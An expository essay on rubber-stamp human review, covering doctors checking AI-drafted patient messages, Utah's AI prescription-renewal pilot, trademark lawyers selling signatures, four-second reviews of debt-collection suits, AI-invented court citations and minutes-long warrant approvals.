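*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages with the help of AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. The doctors missed most of these errors and sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged.

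A doctor may read a good draft and send it unedited because it needs no changes, so missed errors are stronger evidence of inadequate review. The doctors knew that no real patient would act on their replies, so they may have been less careful than usual. But more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, which is probably far more than in a working clinic. If errors are harder to catch when they are rare, doctors who have seen hundreds of good drafts in a row could do worse than those in the experiment.

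Drafts do not necessarily save reading time. Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, studied doctors at UC San Diego Health who had an early version of this software. The doctors spent about 22% longer reading messages than before and no less time replying, and their replies grew longer. The extra reading time is roughly what one would expect if they were checking the drafts as well as reading patients' messages. A clinic that bought the software to save its doctors' time might respond by pressing them to check less.

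A 2024 California law, AB 3030, requires clinics to attach a disclaimer when generative AI writes a message about a patient's health, but exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. A clinic can therefore drop the disclaimer once a doctor clicks "send". If the doctor did not read the draft, the patient gets an unreviewed message with no warning that AI wrote it.

### Utah's prescription renewals without a doctor

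Utah has tried removing the doctor from a routine decision. In January 2026 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The patient answers questions online, and the system either renews the drug or refers the case to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs that a doctor has already prescribed, and excludes those with a high risk of abuse, such as stimulants for ADHD. The company initially charged $4 per renewal.

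Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before they take effect. After that, the system can issue renewals in that class by itself.

When doctors review only the first 250 renewals, their work does not grow with the number of patients. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 21 hours in total. This kind of review is more like a clinical trial than a sign-off, so one can calculate how strong the evidence is. If the doctors found no serious error in 250 cases, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1.2% (3 divided by 250). That would still allow for as many as 1,200 serious errors among 100,000 later renewals. The estimate also assumes that later patients resemble the first 250 and that the company does not change the software in the meantime.

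The calculation also assumes that the reviewing doctors would recognise an error, and the message experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would. But 250 cases are few enough for a doctor to read carefully, and the state could plant faulty renewals among them to measure how many the doctors catch.

Doctors don't always review renewals carefully. At Done Global, clinicians signed refills every 30 seconds for far more dangerous drugs than those Doctronic's system renews, and some of the patients had died. Patients who get a renewal from Doctronic's system at least know that no doctor has looked at it, and the company has malpractice insurance that covers the system's mistakes. But a patient is worse off if a doctor would have read the chart and noticed, say, a kidney test that made the old dose unsafe, and the software doesn't ask about it. Renewing a prescription used to give doctors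 a reason to look at the chart, and under the pilot they no longer have that reason after the 250th patient in each class of drugs.

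## The rule that foreign trademark applicants must use a US lawyer

Since 3 August 2019, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has required people and companies based outside the United States to use a lawyer licensed in a US state when they apply for a US trademark. Tens of thousands of applicants a year now needed a lawyer's name, and the office's disciplinary orders describe in unusual detail how some of them got one and what it cost.

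A trademark is a name or logo that tells buyers who is selling the goods. The US Patent and Trademark Office generally registers one only if the applicant uses it on goods sold in the US. Applicants prove this with a specimen, such as a photo of a labelled product or a screenshot of its page on Amazon, and a declaration signed under penalty of perjury. The office relies on these documents because an examiner cannot visit a seller in Shenzhen.

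### Why the office wanted a US lawyer

The USPTO announced the rule in *Requirement of U.S. Licensed Attorney for Foreign Trademark Applicants and Registrants* (2019). It explained that foreign applications had risen from 70,853 in fiscal year 2015 to 115,402 in 2017, and that applications filed without a lawyer had nearly tripled, to 50,742. Many of the applicants without a lawyer submitted mocked-up or digitally altered specimens, often on the advice of agents abroad who had no right to represent anyone before the office. The office estimated that tens of thousands of applications were tainted.

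The office had little power over these agents. It could order them to explain themselves, but this rarely solved anything, and US prosecutors could seldom prosecute someone abroad for perjury. Agents whom the office barred typically carried on, often on a larger scale. A US lawyer, however, can lose their licence. The office can suspend a lawyer and inform the state bar, and it expected this risk to make lawyers stop false claims before filing them.

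Most commenters supported the proposal, but some worried that applicants would find ways around it. Moran warned in *New Trademark Rule Requires Foreign Applicants and Registrants to Use U.S.-Licensed Attorney* that people were already offering US lawyers money for the use of their names and bar details.

### What the lawyer certifies

A lawyer who files a trademark document certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Lawyers make a similar promise when they sign court papers. To sign a trademark document, the lawyer types their name or another set of characters between two slashes on an online form. The signature is invalid if someone else, such as an assistant, types it, even if the lawyer has read and approved the document.

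The rule doesn't set a length for a reasonable inquiry, but checking an Amazon screenshot should take only a few minutes. In two applications that the lawyer Zhuojingwen Tian filed, the examiner noticed that the product's tag lacked the usual markings and that the listing had no reviews, then searched Amazon and could not find it. Tian could have made the same checks before she signed.

Foreign applicants could not submit the office's cheapest online form without naming a US lawyer. Software can check that a name has been entered, but not whether that person has looked at the specimen.

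### Ten to sixty dollars a signature

The office calculated that foreign applicants who filed without a lawyer in 2017 would have paid lawyers $73.8 million under the rule, not counting applications that arrived through an international treaty system. In a 2017 survey by the American Intellectual Property Law Association, the median charge was $775 for preparing and filing an application and $1,000 for dealing with the examiner afterwards.

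Yiheng Lou, a New York lawyer living in Beijing, charged much less. According to the USPTO's *In the Matter of Yiheng Lou*, he signed a contract in December 2019 with Dingji, a Shenzhen company that prepared applications for Chinese merchants. Dingji paid him $40 an application if he reviewed up to 30 in a month, $30 if he reviewed 31 to 100, and $20 if he reviewed more. The lower rate applied to the whole month's work, so 100 applications earned him $3,000 and 101 earned him $2,020. He had to review 150 to earn $3,000 again. In his busiest months, Dingji paid him for as many as 500 applications, or $10,000.

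Lou told the office that he had adequately reviewed the applications before Dingji filed them, which is possible. At ten minutes each, 500 applications would take about 83 hours, and he would have earned $120 an hour. But he had no direct contact with the applicants. A Dingji employee who was not a lawyer advised them and prepared their files, and the office sent its letters to an email address that only Dingji used. Like David Becerril with his brace orders, Lou could check only what the company had put in the file.

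Di Li, a California lawyer, agreed to review trademark filings for about $10 each. In the summer of 2019 she began working with Seller Growth, a Shenzhen company that advises online retailers, and soon noticed that it was filing altered specimens under her name. She told the USPTO and her clients, wrote about it on her blog and stopped taking new applications for two months. According to the USPTO's *In the Matter of Di Li*, she then made a new agreement, under which Seller Growth paid her $1,000 to $3,000 a month to review 100 to 300 filings. The price included up to 20 replies to examiners' objections. Seller Growth then filed far more than they had agreed, with worse specimens, and entered her signature itself on about 1,086 applications. In all, she became the lawyer on more than 8,000 trademark matters in 18 months.

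Weibo Zhang is the clearest case of a lawyer with too much to review. He had been licensed in New York for less than five months when the rule took effect. In *In the Matter of Weibo Zhang*, he and the USPTO agreed that agents paid him $40 to $60 an application, and that he was the lawyer on about 8,500 applications in 2020 and 9,800 in 2021. If they paid him that rate for every application, he earned between $730,000 and $1.1 million over the two years. A lawyer working 1,500 hours a year could spend about nine minutes on each of the 9,800 applications, with no time left to answer examiners' objections.

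Weibo Zhang filed over 3,000 applications in December 2020, including more than 350 on New Year's Eve. If he worked for 12 hours that day, he had about two minutes for each. He admitted that, because of the volume, he had not always checked whether specimens were authentic.

Lawyers paid by the hour can also review applications poorly. KA, a group of foreign companies, paid the California lawyer Devasena Reddy $100 an hour to review and file applications, according to the USPTO's *In the Matter of Devasena Reddy*. She handled about 2,300 in five months, which would take only 77 hours a month at ten minutes each. She had practised trademark law since at least 2005 and typed every signature herself, yet she acknowledged that some of her reviews were inadequate and said she had not properly understood the rules. An hourly rate removes the lawyer's reason to hurry, but KA still had a reason to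 prefer a lawyer who billed few hours.

### Penalties for typing and for not reading

Lou got a three-month suspension and 21 months' probation, although he said he had reviewed his applications. Reddy admitted that she had not properly reviewed some of hers, and got a reprimand and a year's probation. The main difference between the cases is that Lou had told Dingji to type his signature.

The office can often prove who typed a signature because its system records the network address of the computer that filed the document, but it has no record of how long a lawyer spent reading. It can therefore more easily punish a lawyer who has someone else type the signature than one who types it without reading anything. Making lawyers type their own names slows them down by only a few seconds per application.

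Who entered the signature does not explain every penalty. Li also let a company enter hers, and she got only a reprimand and probation, perhaps because she reported the altered specimens herself. Weibo Zhang received a 90-day suspension and must petition for reinstatement.

For a lawyer with a steady supply of applications, these penalties cost a few months' income. Lou would have lost at most $30,000 in three months at Dingji's rates. Weibo Zhang's earnings averaged between $30,000 and $46,000 a month, so 90 days would cost him around $90,000 to $140,000, perhaps an eighth of what he had made. Some of the conditions may matter more than the suspensions. Reddy and Li, for example, had to search the trademark database weekly for applications that used their names without their knowledge.

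### Lawyers who saw nothing before filing

Yi Wan let a Shenzhen filing company called Huanyee put his name and bar details on its applications, knowing that he would not review them. He typically learned of an application only when an examiner objected to it. In March 2022 he signed a declaration for the USPTO listing applications that Huanyee had filed without review by a US lawyer. The list came to 4,917 after the office removed duplicates. He tried to back away from the declaration in an email that July. According to the USPTO's *In re Shenzhen Huanyee Intellectual Property Co. et al*, the office held him to it because its own records showed that a single Huanyee account had filed documents in all 4,917 applications.

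Huanyee also used Shan Zhu, a New York lawyer who by January 2024 was listed on more than 12,200 applications. The USPTO's *In the Matter of Shan Zhu* records that he had told Huanyee about the signature rules before they began working together. He admitted that Huanyee had typed his signature anyway. He discovered this in 2021 but then failed to stop other agents from doing the same. Investigators found 470 documents that someone else had signed for him. The USPTO had emailed him receipts for 391 of them, which he either ignored or did not read. He worked with eight other agents who each sent him more than 100 cases in a year, and he knew his contact at one of them only as "Sunny".

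Tian's case shows how an agent can prepare signatures before there is anything to sign. The USPTO's *In the Matter of Zhuojingwen Tian* lists 40 filings whose handwritten declarations predated the objections or deadlines they were meant to address, in one case by more than a year. One declaration was used to verify screenshots that did not exist until five months after its date. These pages resemble the preprinted sealed forms for which Texas suspends engineers.

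On one day in March 2022, someone filed five forms with Tian's signature within about an hour, two from Shenzhen and three from Taipei, some 500 miles away. Tian had said she never worked in Taiwan. The office also refused 27 of her more than 2,500 applications because of digitally altered images, and she admitted she had not inquired into some Amazon and eBay screenshots.

Tian never filed a valid answer to the charges. In 2025 an administrative law judge suspended her for a year, followed by two years of probation. The judge declined to find that she had been dishonest, because the limited record did not prove that she meant to deceive. It was also hard to prove that the mortgage servicers' signers meant to deceive.

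### How the office found Huanyee's filings

Huanyee first tried to avoid the rule altogether. In 2021 the office concluded that the company had given false US addresses for Chinese applicants and named Wan or Zhu only when an examiner questioned the address.

Huanyee's filing speed cast doubt on its signatures. On 14 October 2020, one account filed nearly 225 new applications, 169 of them three minutes or less apart. It filed 241 on New Year's Eve and 265 the next day. Speed alone proves little, since a lawyer could review applications all week and submit them together on Friday. But Huanyee used a signing method in which each person types their own name into the form shortly before filing. If the signatures were genuine, hundreds of applicants from different places would have had to take turns on the same few computer networks, at times a few minutes apart.

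In December 2021 the USPTO ended Huanyee's pending applications. BakerHostetler's *USPTO Sanctions Chinese Law Firm for Fraud* puts the number of fraudulent filings at more than 15,000. Marks already registered stayed on the register with a note about the sanctions.

The office revisited these registrations in 2026, saying it had granted them based on false information. In January it notified the owners of the 3,361 applications and registrations that were still live. In April it withdrew the registration decisions and ended the proceedings in the USPTO's *In re Shenzhen Huanyee Intellectual Property Co. Ltd* (2026). According to that order, there were over 19,000 submissions across at least 15,932 trademark records. Many of these are the filings from the 2021 case, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

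In August 2025, the USPTO (2025) announced an even larger sanction. It had terminated more than 52,000 applications and registrations connected to one foreign firm, which had sought out US lawyers, misused their credentials, faked their signatures, and submitted fake specimens. The total is slightly more than the number of applications foreigners filed without a lawyer in fiscal 2017.

In August 2022 the office also made accounts harder to open by requiring users to verify their identity and allowing only US lawyers to sponsor accounts for support staff. Some agents responded by paying for sponsorship. By mid-September the office had suspended several sponsored accounts belonging to foreign lawyers and people who weren't lawyers. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Suspends Attorney-Sponsored Accounts Connected to Foreign Sponsorship Scam* (2022) describes one firm, Lyptus Partners in India, which recruited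 US lawyers on the freelancing sites Upwork and Fiverr. Its chief executive offered to be "your U.S. trademark attorney" for $10.

### How much legal work the rule created

A typical fee in the disciplinary orders was $40. If lawyers had charged that much for each of the 40,727 applications behind the office's estimate of $73.8 million, they would have earned about $1.6 million, or 2% of the estimate.

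The two figures cover different work, because the survey's $775 includes drafting the application, whereas Lou and Weibo Zhang received finished drafts that agents in China had been paid to write. Many foreign applicants presumably hired US lawyers at ordinary fees, and those lawyers rarely appear in disciplinary orders. A fair test would compare the number of applications per lawyer, and the fees, before and after 2019. The office could count the applications in its own database, but measuring fees would require a survey that included the cheapest lawyers.

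Even so, the orders show that a few people were enough to supply the signatures. Weibo Zhang, Zhu and Li together were the lawyers on about 38,500 applications and other matters. In 2021 Weibo Zhang alone handled nearly a fifth as many applications as all foreigners had filed without a lawyer in fiscal 2017. At half an hour each, those applications would have occupied more than three full-time lawyers for the year.

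The price fell this far because many of the new customers wanted only a lawyer's name for the form. In 2017, 56% of foreign applicants already had a lawyer, presumably because they thought the advice was worth paying for. The rule required the other 44% to hire one, and most of them had used an agent or applied on their own. An agent could get the same legal effect from a $20 lawyer as from a $775 one. A lawyer who spoke to each merchant and rejected doubtful specimens would have charged more and filed fewer applications. The rule did not limit how many applications one lawyer could sign, so one careless lawyer could take the work of several careful ones.

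### Did the rule fail?

In the cases that came to light, the rule was a poor check on false claims. Applicants kept submitting fake specimens, now under a lawyer's name. Some agents misused lawyers' signatures as they had misused applicants'. Suspending a lawyer did not stop the agents either, because they could use another of the more than one million lawyers in the US. Huanyee used the names of at least three lawyers. Shenzhen Sellergrowth Network, probably the company that worked with Li, also appears among Weibo Zhang's customers.

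The rule worked better at giving the office someone to question. Before 2019 a barred agent could ignore the office's letters, and Huanyee did not send a substantive reply in 2026 either. But Wan supplied a list of 4,917 unreviewed applications, and Zhu admitted that Huanyee had signed for him. Like Jeffrey Stephan at GMAC, the two lawyers were poor reviewers but useful witnesses, and the office relied on their evidence when it reopened the registrations.

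The rule matters less to the office's power to cancel filings. The office had required people to enter their own signatures since long before 2019. Huanyee had faked the applicants' signatures as well as the lawyers', and the fake applicant signatures alone would have been enough to void the filings. The office needed the filing data to prove the forgery across so many filings, and it would have had that data even if no lawyers had been involved.

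Cancellation also came late and may have hurt merchants who had done nothing wrong. Huanyee filed most of these documents in 2020 and 2021, so some registrations lasted about five years, during which other businesses may have avoided the names. Some of the merchants were probably selling real goods and had paid Huanyee in good faith. Only three owners objected in 2026, and the office let one of them keep its registration. The others may have had no defence, or they may not have received the notices, because the office sent them to the email addresses on file and had found that Huanyee supplied false ones.

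The office's database lists the lawyer on every application, so the office could have noticed Weibo Zhang's 350 applications on the day he filed them, without waiting for false signatures. As a condition of his return, the office wants a detailed plan for reviewing applications thoroughly, and suggests that he might hire more assistants or take fewer clients. It could ask for such a plan from any lawyer who files more than, say, 30 applications in a day, before anyone has complained.

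## Lawyers' signatures on mass debt suits and AI-drafted filings

A US lawyer who signs a court paper makes much the same promise as one who signs a trademark application. In federal civil cases, her signature certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, after a reasonable inquiry, she believes the claims have a basis in law and the factual allegations have evidence behind them. New Jersey's state courts have a similar rule, under which the signature also certifies that the lawyer has read the paper.

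Like the trademark rule, neither specifies how long the inquiry must take. In New Jersey, an opponent who wants the lawyer punished must first warn her and give her a chance to withdraw the paper. This process is of little use when the opponent never comes to court, as often happens in credit card debt suits.

### The "meaningful involvement" test

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a 1977 federal law, separately protects debtors by forbidding debt collectors to mislead people, for example by falsely implying that a letter comes from a lawyer.

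*Clomon v. Jackson* (1993) concerned a $9.42 debt to a magazine publisher. A collection agency sent about a million letters a year for that publisher, on a lawyer's letterhead with a copy of his signature. The lawyer had approved the wording and the computer procedure but never looked at any debtor's file. A federal appeals court held that a lawyer's signature implies he has formed an opinion about that debtor's case, so mass-produced letters with such a signature will almost always mislead.

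In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, Judge Kevin McNulty (2014) traces how other courts extended this rule, known as the "meaningful involvement" test. One of them explained in 1996 that collectors want the signature because a debtor who hears from an attorney "knows the price of poker has just gone up". In 2002 the same court ruled against a lawyer who had personally looked at nearly every account for a few seconds, because he had checked the data for errors but had not judged whether the debts were valid.

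In *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz* (2009), a New York judge set the most demanding version of the review requirement. A lawyer who sues over a credit card debt must read at least the card agreement and the client's file on the debtor. Relying on paralegals or on another lawyer's earlier review is not enough. This is close to the engineers' rule of responsible charge, except that a lawyer may start work after others have prepared the draft.

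### Four seconds for Daniel Bock

Pressler & Pressler, a New Jersey collection firm, sued Daniel Bock in October 2011 over a credit card debt of $8,021.57 plus interest. Its client, Midland Funding, had bought the debt and sent the details electronically. Software and staff without law degrees checked whether Bock was dead or bankrupt, whether his address was valid and whether the legal deadline for suing had passed. They merged the data into a one-page complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, and put it in a queue for Ralph Gulko, the lawyer who approved all the firm's New Jersey complaints. Gulko had the complaint on one screen and the data on another, and he signed by typing "GD", for "good".

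The firm's computer records showed that Bock's file was open for four seconds. Gulko approved 663 of the 673 complaints he went through that day. On an average day he reviewed 300 to 400. At four seconds each, all 673 would have taken about 45 minutes.

The ten rejections suggest that Gulko did look at his screens, and the earlier checks help explain why there were so few. But like Jeffrey Stephan at GMAC, he was comparing a copy with its source and could find little except copying errors and warnings that others had left. Nobody at the firm had seen Bock's card agreement or the contract by which Midland bought the debt, although the complaint began by stating that Midland owned the debt.

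McNulty ruled for Bock in June 2014. He saw nothing wrong with automation and accepted that reasonable people could disagree about how much review a lawyer owes, but "a four-second scan is not it". He held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has:

- drafted it or carefully reviewed it, and
- made a reasonable inquiry, sufficient to believe in good faith that the facts and the law support it.

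McNulty might have given the four seconds less weight if Gulko had learned about the card agreement and the sale of the debt some other way.

The firm objected that nothing in the complaint was false, that consumer debt cases are simple, and that the law does not require collectors to verify a debt before they pursue it. McNulty answered that the complaint falsely implied that a lawyer had studied the case, and that it did not matter whether Bock owed the money.

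Pressler also called its method the "secret sauce" that gave it an advantage in a competitive business, and the arithmetic supports that. Spending 15 minutes on each of 350 complaints would take about 88 hours, a day's work for 17 or 18 lawyers reviewing for five hours each. According to American Banker's *CFPB charges debt collection firm over robo lawsuits*, the firm's website listed 19 lawyers and more than 280 employees. Reviewing complaints this way would have occupied almost all the lawyers, leaving almost nobody to go to court.

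The firm appealed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, and the Federal Trade Commission supported Bock. In July 2016 the appeals court sent the case back without ruling on the test, because the Supreme Court had just stressed that a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury and McNulty had not considered whether Bock had (Rendell, 2016, *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*). In May 2017 McNulty found that misleading a debtor about a lawyer's involvement is a concrete injury, and said he would restore the judgment (McNulty, 2017, *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*). Bock's damages were $1,000, the most the law allows when a debtor proves no financial loss.

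### Tens of thousands of suits per lawyer

The CFPB could demand more than $1,000. In 2014 it sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm. Goodwin's *CFPB settles with law firm over alleged abusive debt collection practices* (2015) reports the allegation that the firm filed more than 350,000 suits in one state between 2009 and 2013. JD Supra's *CFPB settles with debt collection mill* adds that the firm had only eight to 16 lawyers at a time and "hundreds" of other staff. At those numbers, it would have filed roughly 22,000 to 44,000 suits per lawyer over those years.

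The lawyers rarely spent more than a minute on a complaint, and one of them signed over 130,000 in two years, or about 250 per working day. Spending 15 minutes on each of those would have kept 11 lawyers busy for the two years.

Hanna argued that the CFPB had no power to regulate the practice of law, which is normally a matter for each state's highest court. The judge disagreed, and in December 2015 the firm agreed to pay $3.1 million, or about $9 for each of the 350,000 suits.

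In April 2016, the CFPB found that Pressler had filed hundreds of thousands of suits in New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania between 2009 and 2014, and that its lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on each, sometimes under 30 seconds. The firm and two partners had to pay $1 million, at most $5 a suit. A 15-minute review would have cost $15 even at the hypothetical licensing office's $60 an hour, so both firms' penalties were smaller than the cost of the review they had skipped.

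The conditions of the orders probably mattered more. Neither firm may now file or threaten a suit without documents that support the individual debt. Pressler's lawyers must obtain and review those documents, and the firm must keep an electronic record showing that it follows the procedure. According to Smith Debnam's *CFPB penalizes yet another debt collection law firm*, collection firms must be able to demonstrate that their lawyers are actually involved. The CFPB's announced steps do not include a minimum review time, and the orders bind only the firms that agreed to them.

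### Whether the debts were real

Most of the suits probably concerned real debts. Bock, for example, had run up the charges and settled for $3,000. But in the vast majority of Pressler's cases the debtors did not defend themselves, so Pressler won by default and no one tested the evidence.

Hanna's record gives some reason for doubt. According to the CFPB (2014), the firm had dismissed more than 40,000 suits in Georgia since 2009, often, the agency believed, because it could not prove its claims. If the 350,000 suits were also in Georgia, the firm dropped roughly one in nine. Some of the dropped claims may have been valid but not worth the cost of a trial. Even so, a lawyer who had asked for the documents before suing would have found out which claims the firm could not prove.

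### The safe harbour that the CFPB dropped

Collectors objected that judges had invented the meaningful involvement test, and they could fairly say that nobody had told them how to pass it. An appeals court required "some degree of attorney involvement" in 2003 but declined to set a minimum. The *Miller* judge wanted lawyers to review the card agreement and the client's file, while McNulty left the details to later cases. A firm that spent five minutes on each complaint would not know whether it was breaking the law until someone sued it.

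In 2019 the CFPB proposed a safe harbour that would have protected collectors against claims that a lawyer had misrepresented their own involvement in a court filing, but it left this out of the final rule in 2020. NASCUS's *Final debt collection communications rule issued* (2020) quotes the agency's explanation that it had received "questions and comments from many stakeholders". The test for a lawyer's involvement therefore still comes from court decisions and is as vague as before. A list of documents that the lawyer must open, like the one in *Miller*, would be clearer than a minimum review time, which a lawyer could meet by leaving a file open on the screen.

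### Court decisions that do not exist

Lawyers now also sign briefs drafted by AI. Briefs cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and AI models sometimes invent those decisions. The problem became famous with *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York federal judge found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) that he naively assumed the publicity would deter other lawyers.

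Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist in Paris, keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had 129 cases in late May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025), and 712 at the end of that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The list had 1,398 cases in early May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, 1,492 of them in the US.

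The list grew by fewer than three cases a day in the second half of 2025, by more than five a day in early 2026, and by about five a day from May to October. Sanctions have therefore not reduced the rate of new cases, though it may have levelled off. If so, lawyers may be checking more, AI tools may be inventing fewer citations, or judges may have stopped writing about every fake one. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to draft, so the share of them that contain invented citations may be falling.

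Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, attributed 885 of the US cases to people representing themselves and 587 to lawyers. The lawyers' cases numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. People without a lawyer also certify what they sign, but they have no licence to lose, and in Charlotin's entries for late April 2026 judges mostly just warned them.

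### What an invented citation costs the lawyer

Of the 587 US cases that involved lawyers, Vaquill found a monetary sanction in 158 and a professional sanction, such as a suspension, in 116. The median amount was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, counting awards of the other side's legal fees.

If a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs half an hour to look up every citation in a brief, skipping the check saves $150. A $3,000 fine equals the savings on 20 briefs, so a lawyer who cares only about money is better off not checking if fewer than one in 20 unchecked briefs leads to a fine. Embarrassment and lost clients presumably deter more lawyers than the fines do.

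Judges tend to punish lying about an error more harshly than the error itself. In Colorado, a lawyer who falsely blamed an intern served a 90-day suspension. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they corrected the filing. This gives lawyers more reason to admit errors than to check filings before signing them.

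One remedy is to make lawyers who file false citations pay the opponents who catch them. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer whose client had already lost the case because of his false citations. In October 2026 the judge ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Opponents who expect to recover their costs can afford to look up every citation.

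In November, a Delaware judge was more lenient with a lawyer who had only lent his name. Out-of-state lawyers often need a local lawyer to join them in a case. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the local lawyer said he received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken the rules of conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. A fine might have given local lawyers a reason to insist on seeing briefs earlier.

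### Sullivan & Cromwell's two safeguards

Large firms, as well as overworked lawyers at small ones, have filed invented citations. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms on Wall Street, apologised to a bankruptcy judge in Manhattan for a motion with about three dozen errors. Some were citations or quotations that AI had made up, and others were clerical.

The firm had rules against this. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes a letter from Andrew Dietderich, a partner, who said that lawyers had to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and that the firm tracked who had completed them. The firm also had a procedure for reviewing citations. Dietderich said that the people who prepared the motion had not followed the AI policy, and that the citation review had missed the errors.

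The firm surely had the resources to spend half an hour looking up citations, unlike the trademark lawyers who charged $20 an application. It could use its records to confirm that a lawyer had finished the training, but apparently could not use them to confirm, before filing, that anyone had opened the cited cases. Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, found the errors, and Dietderich called to thank it.

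Lawyers still need to check the output of software made for them. Magesh and colleagues found that leading legal research tools produced false material at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Newer versions may do better, but Vaquill's US count includes 30 to 40 cases in which the lawyer had used a product sold to lawyers.

### Who else can check

Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in a minute or two, but in the debt suits, the proof that Midland owned Bock's debt was in a contract that neither Bock nor the judge had seen. It took a lawsuit and the firm's own computer records to show that Gulko had spent four seconds on the case. An opponent who finds an invented decision in a brief does not need such records, because a lawyer who had looked for the decision would have known that it did not exist.

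This check depends on the opponent examining the filings. Amir (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge removed lawyers from a case after learning that both sides had used AI to argue it. Judges can also fail to provide this check. In May, Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in the case of Hannah Payne and suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the trial judge as having used AI.

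Some errors take longer to find, such as misrepresentations of genuine decisions, which Charlotin records separately. An opponent can detect these only by reading the decision and comparing it with the brief. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted fake decisions from a filing but left in the legal claims they had supported. The judge called this a cover-up. If the lawyers had never included the fake citations, the claims would have been just as unsupported, but the lack of support would have been much harder to notice.

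One state has changed its court rules so that filers must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Like the extra affirmation that New York demanded from foreclosure lawyers, this rule requires a second promise from someone who may not have kept the first. Courts could instead run every new filing through software that looks up each citation, and reject any filing that cites a decision the software cannot find. Charlotin has built a checker of this kind. This would remove most invented decisions and take almost none of lawyers' time, but a person, or a much better program, would still have to read the real decisions to see whether they support the argument.

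## Utah judges approving search warrants online

No one argues against a police officer's request for a search warrant, because warning the suspect would give them time to hide the evidence. The judge is often the only person outside law enforcement who sees the request before the search. When a lawyer cites a court decision that doesn't exist, by contrast, the other side can catch it.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search a home. To get one, an officer swears to an affidavit, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a crime took place and that the search will find evidence of it. The warrant must also specify what the police may search and seize. The Supreme Court explained in 1948 that a "neutral and detached magistrate" must decide because police officers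 compete to solve crimes. Probable cause is a low and vague standard. In a 1982 survey, 166 judges expressed it as a percentage of certainty, and their answers ranged from 10% to 90%.

Courts rarely correct a bad warrant afterwards. A defendant can ask a judge to exclude the evidence, but in a study of 7,500 cases in nine counties, such requests succeeded in 0.69% of cases. Even if the warrant was invalid, prosecutors can often use the evidence if the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

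Utah's judges have no financial reason to hurry. They earn salaries, work for a different branch of government from the police, and keep their posts through unopposed elections that they almost always win.

### What the system records

Utah introduced its e-Warrants system in 2008, after a case about how hard it was to get a warrant before alcohol left a driver's blood. An officer fills in a template, and the system alerts the judge on call by text or email, at any hour. The judge opens the request and either approves it or denies it with a reason.

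The system records, to the second, when the officer submitted the request, when the judge first opened it and when the judge decided. The opening time matters most, because without it nobody could tell whether a judge who decided 20 minutes after submission had the request open for all 20 minutes or only the last two. The time between opening and deciding is an upper limit on how long the judge spent reading, since it also includes interruptions and issuing the warrant.

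*Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analyses 33,465 warrant applications that more than 3,200 officers made to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and one in ten took a minute or less. Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually.

### Simple and complex warrants

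The median approval time was 1 minute 58 seconds for drink-driving warrants, which usually authorise a blood test, and 3 minutes 11 seconds for all other warrants. The table gives de Figueiredo and colleagues' figures for approved warrants that involved a single type of crime. The last column is the median length divided by the median time.

| Type of crime | Median affidavit (words) | Median review (min:sec) | Words per minute |
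|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle, mainly drink-driving | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |

Adults read nonfiction at about 238 words per minute, and judges probably read legal documents faster. De Figueiredo and colleagues plotted each affidavit's length and review time, with lines for reading speeds between 350 and 650 words per minute. A judge who reads 350 words per minute could not have finished an affidavit whose review time falls below the 350 line. They concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the affidavits they approved.

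About half of a typical affidavit is standard wording and the officer's qualifications, which makes skimming less worrying. The facts of the case take up a median of 465 words, which an ordinary reader could finish in just under two minutes. The median approval time is 2 minutes 50 seconds, so a judge who goes straight to the facts could read them properly in that time.

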